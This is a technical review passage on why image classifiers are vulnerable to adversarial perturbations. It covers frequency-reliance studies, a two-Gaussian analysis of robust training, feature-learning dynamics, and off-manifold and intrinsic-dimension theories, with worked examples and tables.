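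That only holds against an attacker who doesn't know about the filter, since Chen and colleagues computed the perturbations first and filtered them afterwards. Yin and colleagues had already found that a standard network is sensitive to noise at all but the very lowest frequencies, so an attacker who knows about the filter can put the perturbation into the frequencies that remain. Yin and colleagues argue that this is why defences based on JPEG compression, which mainly discards fine detail, shouldn't withstand a worst-case attack.

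A network that learns to prefer low frequencies might do better than one whose inputs pass through a fixed filter. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, using networks also trained to make their penultimate activations resemble recordings from the human visual cortex. These networks are somewhat more robust than ordinary ones. They estimated which frequencies each network relies on from the frequencies that attacks on it exploit. Reliance on the band from 28 to 56 cycles per image, which people use to recognise objects, correlated strongly with robustness (rank correlation 0.98). Reliance on frequencies below 3.5 cycles per image also correlated with robustness.

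They then trained ordinary networks to favour these bands directly. In 30% or 50% of the training pictures, they scrambled the phases of all other frequencies. This keeps each wave's strength but shifts its position, so the waves no longer add up to recognisable shapes. The networks came to rely more on the intended band, but favouring the 28–56 band made them less robust, and a stronger bias lowered robustness further. Favouring both bands also lowered robustness. Favouring low frequencies alone helped slightly at best, although it changed the networks' frequency profile far more than the brain recordings had. Training on filtered pictures, the more common method, did not improve robustness.

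Two other studies support the same conclusion. *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness* (2023) measured which frequencies matter for recognition by adding noise to one band at a time. Networks were sensitive to a range of frequencies two to four times as wide as the human range. Adversarial training widened it further, whereas simply learning to ignore fine detail should have narrowed it. *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?* (2025) examined networks that classify some images from only a few frequencies. The network that did this most was also the most robust to attack in the comparison, so shortcuts are not necessarily fragile.

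Shao and colleagues also compared the networks' representations with the brain's. They computed the distance between a network's activations for every pair of pictures in a set, did the same with brain scans of people looking at those pictures, and correlated the two lists of distances. The representations of networks trained to favour certain frequencies were only slightly more similar to the brain's than the baseline's were, and much less similar than those of networks trained on brain recordings. By this measure, changing which frequencies a network relies on barely changed the arrangement of its representations. Shao and colleagues suggest that the robustness comes from that arrangement, and that the preference for certain frequencies is a by-product of it.

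## A two-Gaussian model of what robust training does to geometry

Shao and colleagues suggested that robustness comes from how a network arranges its representations. This is hard to test on photographs because nobody knows their true distribution or has a full list of their features. Ilyas and colleagues analysed an artificial problem in which both are known, and derived a formula for how robust training changes the geometry a classifier learns.

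### Two clouds and a learned distance

In this problem an input $x$ is a list of $d$ numbers, and its label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal chance. Each class is a cloud of points with a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution. The two clouds have opposite means, $\mu$ and $-\mu$, and share a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how widely the points scatter around their mean in each direction:

$$x \sim \mathcal{N}(y\mu, \Sigma).$$

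The classifier estimates $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the values that make the training data most probable. It then assigns a new input to the class under which that input is more probable. Because the clouds have the same shape, this is the class whose mean is closer in Mahalanobis distance,

$$\sqrt{(x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu)},$$

which measures each direction in units of its own standard deviation. The rule simplifies to the sign of a weighted sum $w^\top x$, with weights $w = \Sigma^{-1}\mu$.

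In a two-dimensional example, let the mean be $(1, 0.2)$ and the variances 1 and 0.01. The first, strong coordinate has class means 2 apart and a standard deviation of 1, while the second, faint coordinate has class means 0.4 apart and a standard deviation of 0.1. On the earlier scale of usefulness, the faint coordinate scores 0.89 and the strong one 0.71. The classifier's weights are $1/1 = 1$ and $0.2/0.01 = 20$, so it is twenty times as sensitive to a change in the faint coordinate as to an equal change in the strong one.

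### Vulnerability as a mismatch between two distances

An $\ell_2$ limit restricts the length of an attacker's step, regardless of its direction. A step of 0.2 covers a fifth of a standard deviation along the strong direction and two standard deviations along the faint one. A point at the mean of class $+1$ has a score of $1 \cdot 1 + 20 \cdot 0.2 = 5$, and a step of 0.2 in the direction that lowers the score most reduces it by about 4.

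Ilyas and colleagues turn this mismatch into a theorem. Their attacker maximises the classifier's loss (the negative log-likelihood) minus a price $C$ for the squared length of the perturbation. On average, the attack raises the loss of the standard classifier by

$$\mathrm{tr}\left[\left(I + (C\Sigma - I)^{-1}\right)^2\right] - d.$$

For a fixed total variance, this rise is smallest when the cloud is round, with $\Sigma$ a multiple of the identity matrix $I$. The learned distance is then proportional to the one that limits the attacker. The penalty coefficient on the perturbation must exceed the inverse of the smallest variance, because otherwise the attacker would do best by pushing points infinitely far along the direction with that variance.

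With $C = 200$, the loss in the example rises by 3.01, and the faint direction accounts for 3.00 of that. For a round cloud with the same total variance, 0.505 in each direction, the loss rises by only 0.04.

However, this theorem is about the loss, not the number of wrong answers, and its formula doesn't include the mean $\mu$. If the mean were $(1, 0)$, the faint coordinate would have nothing to do with the class, but the loss would still rise by 3.01. The classifier would give that coordinate no weight, so changing it would never alter an answer. A mismatch of distances therefore produces adversarial examples only where the classes also differ along the mismatched direction, which is where the fragile feature is useful.

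### The covariance that robust training learns

In the robust version of the problem, the classifier fits its mean and covariance by adversarial training with an $\ell_2$ limit of $\varepsilon$. Ilyas and colleagues prove that the learned mean is still $\mu$, but the learned covariance becomes

$$\Sigma_r = \frac{1}{2}\Sigma + \frac{1}{\lambda} I + \sqrt{\frac{1}{\lambda}\Sigma + \frac{1}{4}\Sigma^2}.$$

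Without an attack, $1/\lambda$ is zero and the formula gives $\Sigma$. As the attack size grows, so does $1/\lambda$.

The formula comes from two conditions. For a given fit, the attacker's best move is to push every point outward from the mean of its own class, proportionally further in directions where the fitted variance is small. For a given attack, the best fit is the covariance of the perturbed points. Let $s$ be the true standard deviation along one of the principal directions of $\Sigma$ and $s_r$ the learned one. Both conditions hold when

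$$s_r = \frac{s}{2} + \sqrt{\frac{s^2}{4} + \frac{1}{\lambda}},$$

which is the covariance formula rewritten for a single direction. A direction with almost no variance ends up with a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{\lambda}$, while a direction with a large variance barely changes.

The result has two restrictions. First, Ilyas and colleagues solve a slightly relaxed problem, in which the attacker perturbs all points by one linear rule and only the average squared size of the perturbations has to equal $\varepsilon^2$. This problem approaches the original one in high dimensions, where nearly all the perturbations have almost the same length. Second, the proof requires the attack to be smaller than some threshold that depends on $\Sigma$. Their argument covers attacks up to about the smallest standard deviation in the data, and they did not try to find the largest size that would work.

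### The example in numbers

Set $1/\lambda = 0.1$. The learned variances are then

$$0.5 + 0.1 + \sqrt{0.1 + 0.25} \approx 1.19 \quad \text{and} \quad 0.005 + 0.1 + \sqrt{0.001 + 0.000025} \approx 0.137,$$

and the weights $\Sigma_r^{-1}\mu$ are $1/1.19 \approx 0.84$ and $0.2/0.137 \approx 1.46$. The faint weight was 20 times the strong one and is now 1.7 times as large.

For any weights $w$, the accuracy under an $\ell_2$ attack of size $\varepsilon$ has an exact formula, because the attacker's best step goes straight against the weights and lowers the score by $\varepsilon \|w\|_2$. It is

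$$\Phi\left(\frac{w^\top \mu - \varepsilon \|w\|_2}{\sqrt{w^\top \Sigma w}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a bell curve that lies below $z$ standard deviations. Setting $\varepsilon = 0$ gives clean accuracy.

| Classifier | Weights | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack, $\ell_2$ 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fit | (1, 20) | 98.7% | 67.2% |
| Robust fit, $1/\lambda = 0.1$ | (0.84, 1.46) | 90.8% | 82.4% |
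| Strong coordinate only | (1, 0) | 84.1% | 78.8% |
| Best possible against 0.2 | (0.91, 1.92) | 91.8% | 82.5% |

The robust fit loses 8 points of clean accuracy and gains 15 points under attack. It also does better under attack than a classifier that ignores the faint coordinate. An attacker must use the whole budget of 0.2 along the faint direction to cancel the average difference between the classes there. That leaves the strong coordinate unchanged, so a small weight on the faint coordinate still helps.

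The last row uses the most accurate rule under attack. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, 2026) gives its weights as $(\Sigma + \tau I)^{-1}\mu$, where $\tau$ solves $\tau\,\|(\Sigma + \tau I)^{-1}\mu\|_2 = \varepsilon$. In the example, $\tau$ is about 0.094. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (2020) proves that the optimal $\ell_2$-robust classifiers for two Gaussians with a shared covariance are linear, so a curved boundary would do no better.

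The robust fit nearly matches the best rule, although its training attack was larger than 0.2. The attack increases the standard deviations from 1 to 1.09 and from 0.1 to 0.37, so the root-mean-square perturbation is $\sqrt{0.09^2 + 0.27^2} \approx 0.285$. This is nearly three times the smaller standard deviation and outside the range the proof covers. The numbers still satisfy both conditions behind the formula, but in two dimensions the relaxed problem only roughly approximates the original. The example therefore illustrates the formula but doesn't predict exactly what adversarial training would do.

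### A rounder covariance for a less fragile classifier

Robust training makes the learned covariance rounder. Its participation ratio, which measures the fitted dimension, rises from $1.01^2/1.0001 \approx 1.02$ to $1.329^2/1.439 \approx 1.23$. The classifier also relies less on the faint, non-robust coordinate, which supplies 4 of the 5 units of score at the class mean in the standard fit but about a quarter of the score in the robust fit. Both changes happen because robust training increases the fitted variance of the faint coordinate, as if it were noisier, and this reduces its weight in the score.

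This rise is only in the classifier's estimate of how a class is spread out. The inputs, which stand in for the image manifold, still have a participation ratio of 1.02. Robust training rotates the boundary of the class region, which remains a half-plane. The model computes a single number, so it has no meaningful representation manifold.

The rounder covariance is one of two ways to describe the same classifier. *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification* (2020) proves that the best robust classifier is also the best ordinary classifier for a different problem, with the original covariance and the class means moved closer together. In the example, the attack moves the mean from $(1, 0.2)$ to about $(0.91, 0.02)$, which removes nine tenths of the faint signal. Dividing these means by the original variances, 1 and 0.01, gives the weights $(0.91, 1.92)$ again.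 The best robust classifier therefore fits both a rounder covariance (participation ratio 1.19) with the original means and the original covariance (participation ratio 1.02) with the new means. Its outputs are the same under either description, so they can't show which geometry to attribute to it.

The direction of the weights doesn't have this ambiguity. For a linear classifier, the gradient of the score with respect to the input is $w$, and Ilyas and colleagues prove that robust training aligns it more closely with the line between the class means. Their theorem covers the worst case over all possible means, where the cosine of the angle between the two is $2\sqrt{\kappa}/(1+\kappa)$ and $\kappa$ is the ratio of the largest learned variance to the smallest. In the example, $\kappa$ falls from 100 to 8.7 and the worst angle from 79° to 53°. For the mean $(1, 0.2)$, the angle falls from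 76° to 49°. They suggest this closer alignment explains the earlier observation that the input gradients of robust networks look more meaningful to people.

Ridge regression, a standard method that penalises large weights, also adds a multiple of the identity to a covariance. Sabelli (2026), in *Homogenization of $\ell_2$-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*, analyses stochastic gradient descent on an adversarial least-squares problem and finds that when training converges, it converges to the solution of a ridge regression, with a penalty strength that training itself determines.

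### Why training picks the fragile solution

In the Gaussian problem, the fragile classifier is more accurate, so standard training favors it. The model doesn't cover the case where a robust classifier and a fragile one are equally accurate on clean data. Li and Li (2024) construct such a case in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* and follow the training step by step.

Each input is made up of patches, as a photograph could be. Each class has one robust and one non-robust feature, and every patch contains one of the two plus random noise. The robust feature is strong but appears in few patches, like a cat's ears. The non-robust feature is about as weak as the noise but appears in most patches, like a faint texture. The attacker can change a patch by about the strength of the non-robust feature, which is enough to replace it with another class's. A small convolutional network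 with one hidden layer can classify clean inputs almost perfectly using either kind of feature alone.

Each filter in the network starts with tiny random weights on both features, and these weights grow during training. The activation function is cubic near zero, so the growth of a feature's weight depends on the sum of the cubes of the feature's strengths over all patches, and speeds up as the weight increases. Li and Li's simulation has one robust patch of strength 2 and fifteen non-robust patches of strength 1. The sums are $2^3 = 8$ and $15 \times 1^3 = 15$, so the weight on the non-robust feature grows faster and soon becomes much larger. Once the network fits the data with this feature, the loss is close to zero and there is little gradient left to learn the robust one. Li and Li prove that for large enough dimensions, standard training on such data almost always ends with high clean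 accuracy and almost no robust accuracy. A perturbation built by a fixed rule that doesn't depend on the trained network is enough to fool it.

Adversarial training begins the same way. While the weights are small, the gradients that the attack follows are small too, and the non-robust feature grows faster. Once the network depends on that feature, the attack erases it from the training inputs, and it stops growing. The attack can only weaken the robust feature. In the simulation, an attack of size 1.2 reduces its strength from 2 to 0.8, which slows its growth to $0.4^3$, about 6% of the normal rate, but does not stop it. The simulated network reached perfect clean accuracy while its robust accuracy stayed at zero, and at about epoch 150 the robust feature and robust accuracy began to rise.

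Li and Li looked for the same pattern in real networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. They rebuilt the images in the manner of the robustified and non-robust datasets and tracked how well a network classified each version during training. With standard training, networks mainly learned to classify the non-robust version. Adversarial training suppressed that learning and improved accuracy on the robustified version.

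This evidence is weaker than the theorem. Since the non-robust images come from a standard network, I would expect another standard network to classify them more accurately than a robust one does. The theory also leaves out the entanglement that Springer and colleagues described, because all its features are perpendicular and no patch contains both robust and non-robust features. Li and Li list two further limits. Their network has only two layers, and their training attack takes one gradient step, while PGD takes many.

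### Many dimensions and limited data

The Gaussian formulas assume unlimited training data. With finite data, the classifier's weights contain estimation errors, which an attacker can also exploit. Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues (2024), in *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training*, study linear classifiers when the numbers of dimensions and training examples are both very large, with a fixed ratio between them.

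All inputs come from one Gaussian cloud centred on zero. A hidden weight vector, the "teacher", labels each input by the side of a plane it falls on, with some noise. The classifier, or "student", is trained to recover the teacher. The inputs contain blocks of features that differ in variance and in how much they affect the teacher's labels. The attacker and the defender can each allocate more of their budgets to some directions than to others.

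Tanner and colleagues split the error under attack into clean error and boundary error, the share of inputs that the student classifies correctly but that an attacker can push across its decision boundary. They derive exact values for both by solving eight coupled equations, and the results agree well with simulations in 1,000 dimensions. The student's alignment with the teacher and the size of its weights in the directions open to attack determine the errors. At a fixed attack strength, better alignment lowers the clean error but raises the boundary error.

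If all features are of one type, adversarial training stops mattering once data are plentiful, because its effect on either error shrinks at least as fast as the number of examples per dimension grows. Similarly, when all variances in the two-Gaussian model are equal, adding $\tau$ to each rescales the weight vector without changing its direction. Robust training can change the limiting classifier only if it can shift weight from less robust directions to more robust ones.

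With one robust and one non-robust block, the results depend on which block the defender protects. Protecting the non-robust block more raised the clean error and lowered the boundary error, so the total error could rise or fall. Tanner and colleagues prove that it falls when the attack is small enough. Protecting both blocks equally also worked well, because the robust features have enough margin that the protection affects them little.

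If the attack concentrates on features that are irrelevant to the teacher's labels, strong enough adversarial training reduces the boundary error to zero without raising the clean error. The two errors trade off only along directions that carry information about the label, and then the best training strength has to be found by trial.

Some of the remaining boundary error comes from the standard definition of error, which counts a changed answer as wrong even when the attacker has pushed the input across the teacher's own boundary and the correct label has changed too. Tanner and colleagues define a class-preserving error that excludes such perturbations, and find that with plenty of data it reaches a lower level than the ordinary error under attack. *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (2025) gives a fuller theory of these label-preserving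 attacks, which are more like attacks on photographs, where a small perturbation doesn't change what the picture shows. The 67.2% in the two-Gaussian example counts every flipped answer, even though an input that crosses the standard classifier's boundary is more probable under the other class.

### A test for non-robust components

Tanner and colleagues also applied their measure of robustness to real images. Unlike Prach and Lampert, who filtered principal components by their rank in variance, they sorted components by a robustness score:

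1. Convert the images to principal components, keeping the first 2,500 for CIFAR-10 and the first 500 for FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing.
2. Train a linear classifier to tell two groups of images apart. For CIFAR-10 these were two of the ten classes, and for FashionMNIST the odd- and even-numbered classes.
3. For each component, add up its contributions to the correct answer over the training images, and subtract a penalty for the attack.
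4. Call the components above a cutoff robust and the rest non-robust, then restrict the attacker to one group at a time.

| Attack restricted to | CIFAR-10 error | FashionMNIST error |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 22.25% | 3.96% |
| Robust components | 22.30% | 4.27% |
| Non-robust components | 26.45% | 5.95% |
| None (all components open) | 26.45% | 6.35% |

On CIFAR-10, an attack on the non-robust components alone does as much damage as an attack on all of them. On FashionMNIST, it causes most of that damage. But Tanner and colleagues picked each cutoff by hand to make the non-robust group account for most of the boundary error, so this result is partly true by construction. The experiment shows that hand-picked cutoffs can sort components into a harmless and a vulnerable group for one linear classifier. Showing that the sorting is a property of the images would require a cutoff fixed in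 advance or a second classifier.

Training on CIFAR-10 with equal protection for all components gave a clean error of 19.50%, and protecting them in inverse proportion to their variance gave 19.65%. Protecting the high-variance components most gave 22.10%. The first two errors are well below the undefended classifier's 22.25%, although the theory for unlimited data predicts that protection lowers clean accuracy. The undefended classifier had overfitted badly, with a training error of only 7.49%, so protection probably helped by reducing overfitting, as an ordinary penalty on large weights does.

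### Where images may depart from the models

A Gaussian cloud varies independently along each of its principal directions, even those with little variance. Photographs may not, if their low-variance components are mostly bends in a low-dimensional surface, as Prach and Lampert's dimension estimate suggests. A covariance matrix captures the width of such bends but not their shape. The loss of accuracy in the worked example may not carry over to photographs either. According to *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (2026), Javanmard and Mehrabi showed in 2024 that when data have a low-dimensional latent structure, a classifier can be nearly optimal for both clean and robust accuracy. Ilyas and colleagues also describe a problem similar to their own in which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust boundary exists, but only robust training produces it.

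Robust training can only turn a linear boundary as a whole, but it can bend a deep network's boundary locally. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, prove that if the classifier may take any form, the boundary of the best robust classifier stays close to that of the most accurate one. The largest gap is of order $\varepsilon$ or $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, depending on how regular the most accurate boundary is. This guarantee is informative for small attacks, but the attack in the worked example is not small, since it is twice the faint standard deviation.

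The models also give every feature its own direction, so none of them can represent a network that has to fit more features than it has dimensions. Except for Li and Li's network, their classifiers are linear, so the class region is always half of the input space. The models can't show whether robust training makes a deep network's class region narrower in some directions, or in how many.

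## Theories that place the vulnerability in directions off the image manifold

The Gaussian models give the data some variance in every direction of input space, so training constrains the classifier in all of them. Photographs may instead lie near a low-dimensional surface. Most directions would then lead away from all photographs, into regions where standard training never evaluates the network. Several theories attribute adversarial examples to these directions.

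### Many directions and few images

Suppose a picture has two values, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and $x_2$ is zero in every real picture. Cats have $x_1 \geq 1$ and dogs have $x_1 \leq -1$, so the image manifold lies along a horizontal line. The vertical boundary $x_1 = 0$ is a distance of 1 from the nearest cat. The tilted boundary $x_1 + 20x_2 = 0$ classifies every real picture the same way, but its distance from that cat is $1/\sqrt{1+20^2} \approx 0.05$. The shortest path from that cat to the tilted boundary is almost straight down, a direction in which real pictures do not vary.

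With only one unused direction, the classifier needs a weight of about 20 on it for the boundary to come this close. A two-dimensional surface in the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10 leaves 3,070 unused directions, and a weight of 0.36 on each is enough, since $0.36 \times \sqrt{3070} \approx 20$. The classifier is less sensitive to any single unused direction than to the useful one, yet an attacker can cross the boundary by changing each unused coordinate by less than 0.001.

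Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, call the number of directions off the image manifold its codimension. An attacker can perturb any picture on the manifold by up to $\varepsilon$, so a robust classifier has to be right throughout a tube of radius $\varepsilon$ around the manifold. The tube has the full dimension of the input space, but the training pictures all lie on the manifold inside it.

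Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) tested the effect of codimension alone by training networks to separate two circles of radius 1 and 3, then adding dimensions in which the data did not vary. The best possible boundary stays at a distance of 1 from both circles however many dimensions are added, but the trained networks became steadily easier to fool. Over 90% of the perturbations in codimensions 10, 100 and 500 were within 10 degrees of perpendicular to the circle. These angles are weaker evidence for the off-manifold explanation than the loss of robustness, because in hundreds of dimensions almost any direction is nearly perpendicular to a curve.

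Adversarial training checks a ball around each training picture, and these balls may cover very little of the tube around the image manifold. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell give the example of two parallel square sheets, 20 units wide and 2 units apart. A grid of 450 training points puts every point of the sheets within 1 unit of a training point. By their formula, balls of radius 1 around the training points cover at most 3.5% of the tube of radius 1 around the sheets in 102 dimensions, and at most 0.12% in 3,072. In high dimensions, nearly all of the tube's volume is close to its outer edge, and a ball reaches that far only directly above its centre.

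Networks trained adversarially on the sheets were still vulnerable to attacks smaller than the training attack, and became more vulnerable as the codimension grew. Training on 6,498 points reduced the vulnerability but didn't eliminate it. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training point, withstood all the attacks in this test with only 450 points. Moving a picture in a direction that neither sheet uses adds the same amount to its squared distance from every training point, so its closest neighbour doesn't change.

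Khoury and Hadfield-Menell prove that on such $k$-dimensional sheets, the guarantee for ball-based training needs at least $2^{k/2}$ times as many points as the one for nearest neighbours, a factor of about 33,000 for $k = 30$. This is a worst case, because the proof assumes that a network could output any label outside the balls, while real networks extrapolate from them.

### A boundary with shallow dimples

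The codimension argument shows that a boundary can pass close to every image, but not why training would produce such a boundary. Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, propose an explanation based on how training proceeds.

One simulation represents the image manifold as a flat sheet in a box, with clusters of two classes alternating like the squares of a chessboard. The network's decision boundary lay almost flat against the whole sheet, passing just below the clusters of one class and just above those of the other, rather than forming the vertical walls between clusters that one might expect.

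"The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning" divides training into two phases. In the clinging phase, misclassified images pull the decision boundary toward the image manifold. In the dimpling phase, the boundary develops shallow bumps that put each cluster of images on its correct side. Shallow bumps are easier to learn than sharp ones, and they are enough if the network's score changes steeply in the direction perpendicular to the manifold. Because of that steepness, every image also has an adversarial example a short distance away in that direction.

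On CIFAR-10, the average distance from test images to a ResNet-50's decision boundary fell quickly in the first few epochs and then fluctuated, as the two-phase account of training predicts. But Shamir and colleagues note that the distance was already small before training began, because a random boundary in so many dimensions passes close to most points.

They also measured how far adversarial perturbations point off the image manifold. They approximated the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture to a short list of numbers and rebuilds the picture from them. Small changes to these numbers move the rebuilt picture along the manifold, which gives the manifold's directions near that picture. They then ran $\ell_2$ attacks that were unrestricted, confined to those directions, or confined to the perpendicular ones.

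| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values per picture | 784 | 3,072 | 150,528 |
| Dimensions of the approximate manifold | 16 | 128 | 3,584 |
| Length of a perturbation divided by the length of its on-manifold part | 3.68 | 5.59 | 5.5 |
| Expected ratio for a random direction | 7 | 4.89 | 6.48 |
| Distance needed on the manifold, relative to an unrestricted attack | 364% | 623% | 570% |
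| Distance needed off the manifold, relative to an unrestricted attack | 103% | 101% | 102% |

The on-manifold attacks had to go four to six times as far. This adds little support for the model beyond the third row, because the last two rows mostly follow from it. If the network's score is nearly linear around a picture, and a CIFAR-10 perturbation is 5.59 times as long as its on-manifold part, then an attack confined to the manifold must go about 5.59 times as far as an unrestricted one, and an attack confined to the perpendicular directions only about 2% farther.

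The ratios are close to what a random direction would give. Perturbations are more perpendicular to the manifold than a random direction on CIFAR-10, but less so on MNIST and ImageNet. The networks therefore respond about as strongly to a typical manifold direction as to any other, and attacks leave the manifold because few directions lie along it. This supports the codimension argument, but it is weak evidence that networks develop especially steep slopes perpendicular to the manifold, which the dimpled manifold model also requires.

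The approximate manifold is also crude. Shamir and colleagues report that the rebuilt CIFAR-10 pictures were on average 7.88 away from the originals, while the unrestricted attack needed a perturbation of about 0.3. They computed the manifold's directions at the rebuilt pictures, which were about 26 times as far from the originals as the adversarial examples were.

A newer measurement gives firmer evidence that many of the vulnerable directions lie off the manifold. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) reports finding more than 50 separate adversarial directions around every CIFAR-10 test picture. Most estimates of the intrinsic dimension of CIFAR-10 are around 30, so if they are roughly right, the image manifold can't contain all of these directions. The same search found fewer than 30 for over 95% of MNIST pictures, probably because most MNIST pixels are already at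 the edge of the allowed range.

### What adversarial training does to the dimples

In the dimpled manifold model, adversarial training moves each training image a short distance off the manifold, past the decision boundary, and keeps its label. This thickens the set of training images, so the network has to deepen the dimples in its boundary to classify them all correctly, but the boundary's overall shape hardly changes. Shamir and colleagues contrast this with the account of Ilyas and colleagues, in which adversarial training makes a network learn different features.

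Deeper dimples would explain two known effects. They require the decision boundary to turn more sharply between neighbouring clusters of different classes, which could lower clean accuracy. They also make the off-manifold route longer, so the on-manifold route becomes a relatively better option for an attack, which could be why attacks on robust networks often produce visible traces of the target class.

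*The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* confirms that the decision boundary is farther from test images in a robust network than in a standard one, on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. But every account of robustness predicts this. The distinctive prediction of the off-manifold theories is that adversarial training increases the distance to the boundary off the manifold and leaves the distance along the manifold about the same. Shamir and colleagues measured these distances in standard networks, so their results don't test this prediction.

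### Why mislabelled adversarial images teach a working classifier

The two accounts differ most clearly over the relabelled datasets. Ilyas and colleagues argue that the new network classifies ordinary pictures accurately because the perturbations contain faint patterns of the target class.

Shamir and colleagues explain the result without any such patterns. Let every real picture have height 0, and let the network call everything above its boundary a cat. The first network's boundary runs 1 unit below the cats and 1 unit above the dogs. The attack lowers every cat by 2 units and labels it "dog", and raises every dog by 2 units and labels it "cat". A new network trained on these pictures learns a boundary 1 unit above the lowered cats and 1 unit below the raised dogs. This is the same as the first network's boundary, so the new network classifies real cats and dogs correctly.

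For the explanation to work, something in training has to keep the new dimples about as shallow as the old ones. If the new boundary ran 3 units below the raised dogs, real dogs would be on the cat side. A flat boundary at height 0 would also fit all the relabelled pictures, and with twice the margin, but every real picture would lie exactly on it.

The perturbations that Nakkiran designed not to transfer are a more serious problem. They are small and flip the attacked network's answer, and the diagram of heights doesn't distinguish them from ordinary perturbations. A new network trained on them should therefore learn to classify real pictures, but it doesn't. The best reply is that the diagram reduces thousands of off-manifold directions to one. An ordinary attack may move pictures along directions that a new network would also use, and Nakkiran's attack may avoid those directions.

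That reply needs to explain why separately trained networks would use the same off-manifold directions. Shamir and colleagues list the transfer of perturbations between networks as their main open problem and hope the shared shape of the image manifold will help explain it. The non-robust features account already explains transfer but not Nakkiran's perturbations. Engstrom and colleagues accept that high dimensionality can produce vulnerability without any useful feature.

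Shamir and colleagues regard the accounts as complementary and associate the off-manifold directions with non-robust features. A direction in which real pictures don't vary at all can't help predict their class, so the association works only if "off-manifold" means directions in which pictures vary slightly. An autoencoder with 128 dimensions discards most of this slight variation, but Prach and Lampert's standard network classified most CIFAR-10 pictures correctly from faint variation alone.

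### The gap between pixel count and intrinsic dimension

Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, prove a version of the codimension argument for trained networks. They first estimate the dimension of the image manifold for several datasets using three methods. Local PCA counts the directions that carry variance in small neighbourhoods, while the maximum-likelihood and two-nearest-neighbour methods use distances to nearby points.

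| Pictures | Values per picture | Local PCA | Maximum likelihood | Two nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 38 | 13.36 | 14.90 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 9 | 27.66 | 31.65 |
| ImageNet dogs and churches, 64 × 64 | 12,288 | 12 | 20.88 | 28.93 |
| The same pictures, 320 × 320 | 307,200 | 12 | 22.75 | 31.27 |

Methods for estimating intrinsic dimension give conflicting results on whether MNIST or CIFAR-10 has the higher dimension. By every method, though, the intrinsic dimension is far below the pixel count. For the dog and church images, the gap grows with resolution because the pixel count rises while the intrinsic dimension barely changes.

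Their theorem concerns two-layer networks trained to convergence on several clusters of points. Each cluster has $d$ intrinsic dimensions, lies in a space of $D$ dimensions, and is shifted by its own small random offset. If the cluster centres are nearly perpendicular and certain other conditions hold, the trained network almost always classifies new points correctly, but an off-manifold perturbation can change the predicted class. As the gap $D - d$ grows, the change needed per coordinate shrinks toward zero.

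The result is weaker for attacks limited by $\ell_2$ length. The bound on the required length falls at first, then levels off at a value no smaller than the bound for an attack along the manifold. Only the $\ell_\infty$ size vanishes, because a perturbation of fixed length needs smaller changes per coordinate as it spreads over more coordinates.

The proof is also close to the non-robust features account. The off-manifold attack direction is the sum of the clusters' offsets, each with the sign of its label. New pictures from a cluster share its offset, so this direction predicts their labels too. In the terms of Ilyas and colleagues, it is a useful but non-robust feature when perturbations are limited in $\ell_\infty$ norm. Haldar and colleagues note that if the data had no extent in the unused directions, a fully trained network would have no weight there. The vulnerability that Melamed,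 Yehudai and Vardi found in that setting comes from large random initial weights that training never removes.

The cleanest experiment added a grey border to MNIST pictures. A border 3 pixels wide raises the number of pixels from 784 to 1,156 without changing the distance between any two pictures. As the border grew, the $\ell_2$ perturbation needed to fool the networks shrank and then levelled off, as the theorem predicts.

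Haldar and colleagues also trained networks on the dogs and churches at three resolutions and found that the networks were more vulnerable at higher resolutions. This comparison is harder to interpret because they used the same $\ell_\infty$ limits throughout, and the same limit allows a perturbation five times as long in $\ell_2$ when an image has 25 times as many values.

The same issue affects a larger study of resolution. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that the average squared change per value needed to fool a network fell from $6.67 \times 10^{-4}$ at a resolution of 64 to $4.32 \times 10^{-5}$ at 400. The number of values rose about 39-fold over that range, so the total $\ell_2$ length of the perturbation grew by about 60%. The length of the image grew 6.25-fold, so the ratio of perturbation length to image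 length fell to about a quarter of its value at 64. The study leaves open whether the cause is high-dimensional geometry, the structure of real images or the networks.

### Why reducing the dimension often fails

Reducing images to their principal components has not made networks robust in practice, though it should if unused directions caused the vulnerability, because it deletes those directions. In *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability*, Haldar, Xing and colleagues (2024) try to explain this by redefining "off-manifold" directions as low-variance ones, which can still carry information about the class.

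In one example, a network has to distinguish birds from insects. Wing length varies a lot and separates most of them, but some insects have longer wings than a hummingbird. The presence of a beak distinguishes the birds in these cases, but it varies much less than wing length, so it counts as off-manifold. The best boundary uses both features and stays well away from every animal.

Gradient descent takes a long time to find that boundary. The loss curves most steeply along high-variance directions, which limits the step size. Small steps make slow progress along low-variance directions, where the loss is nearly flat. Haldar and colleagues prove for linear and two-layer linear models that the number of steps needed grows with the square of the ratio of the two standard deviations, so a direction with a tenth of the spread takes about 100 times as many steps. Meanwhile, wing length classifies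 most animals correctly, so the loss is low and training seems to have finished.

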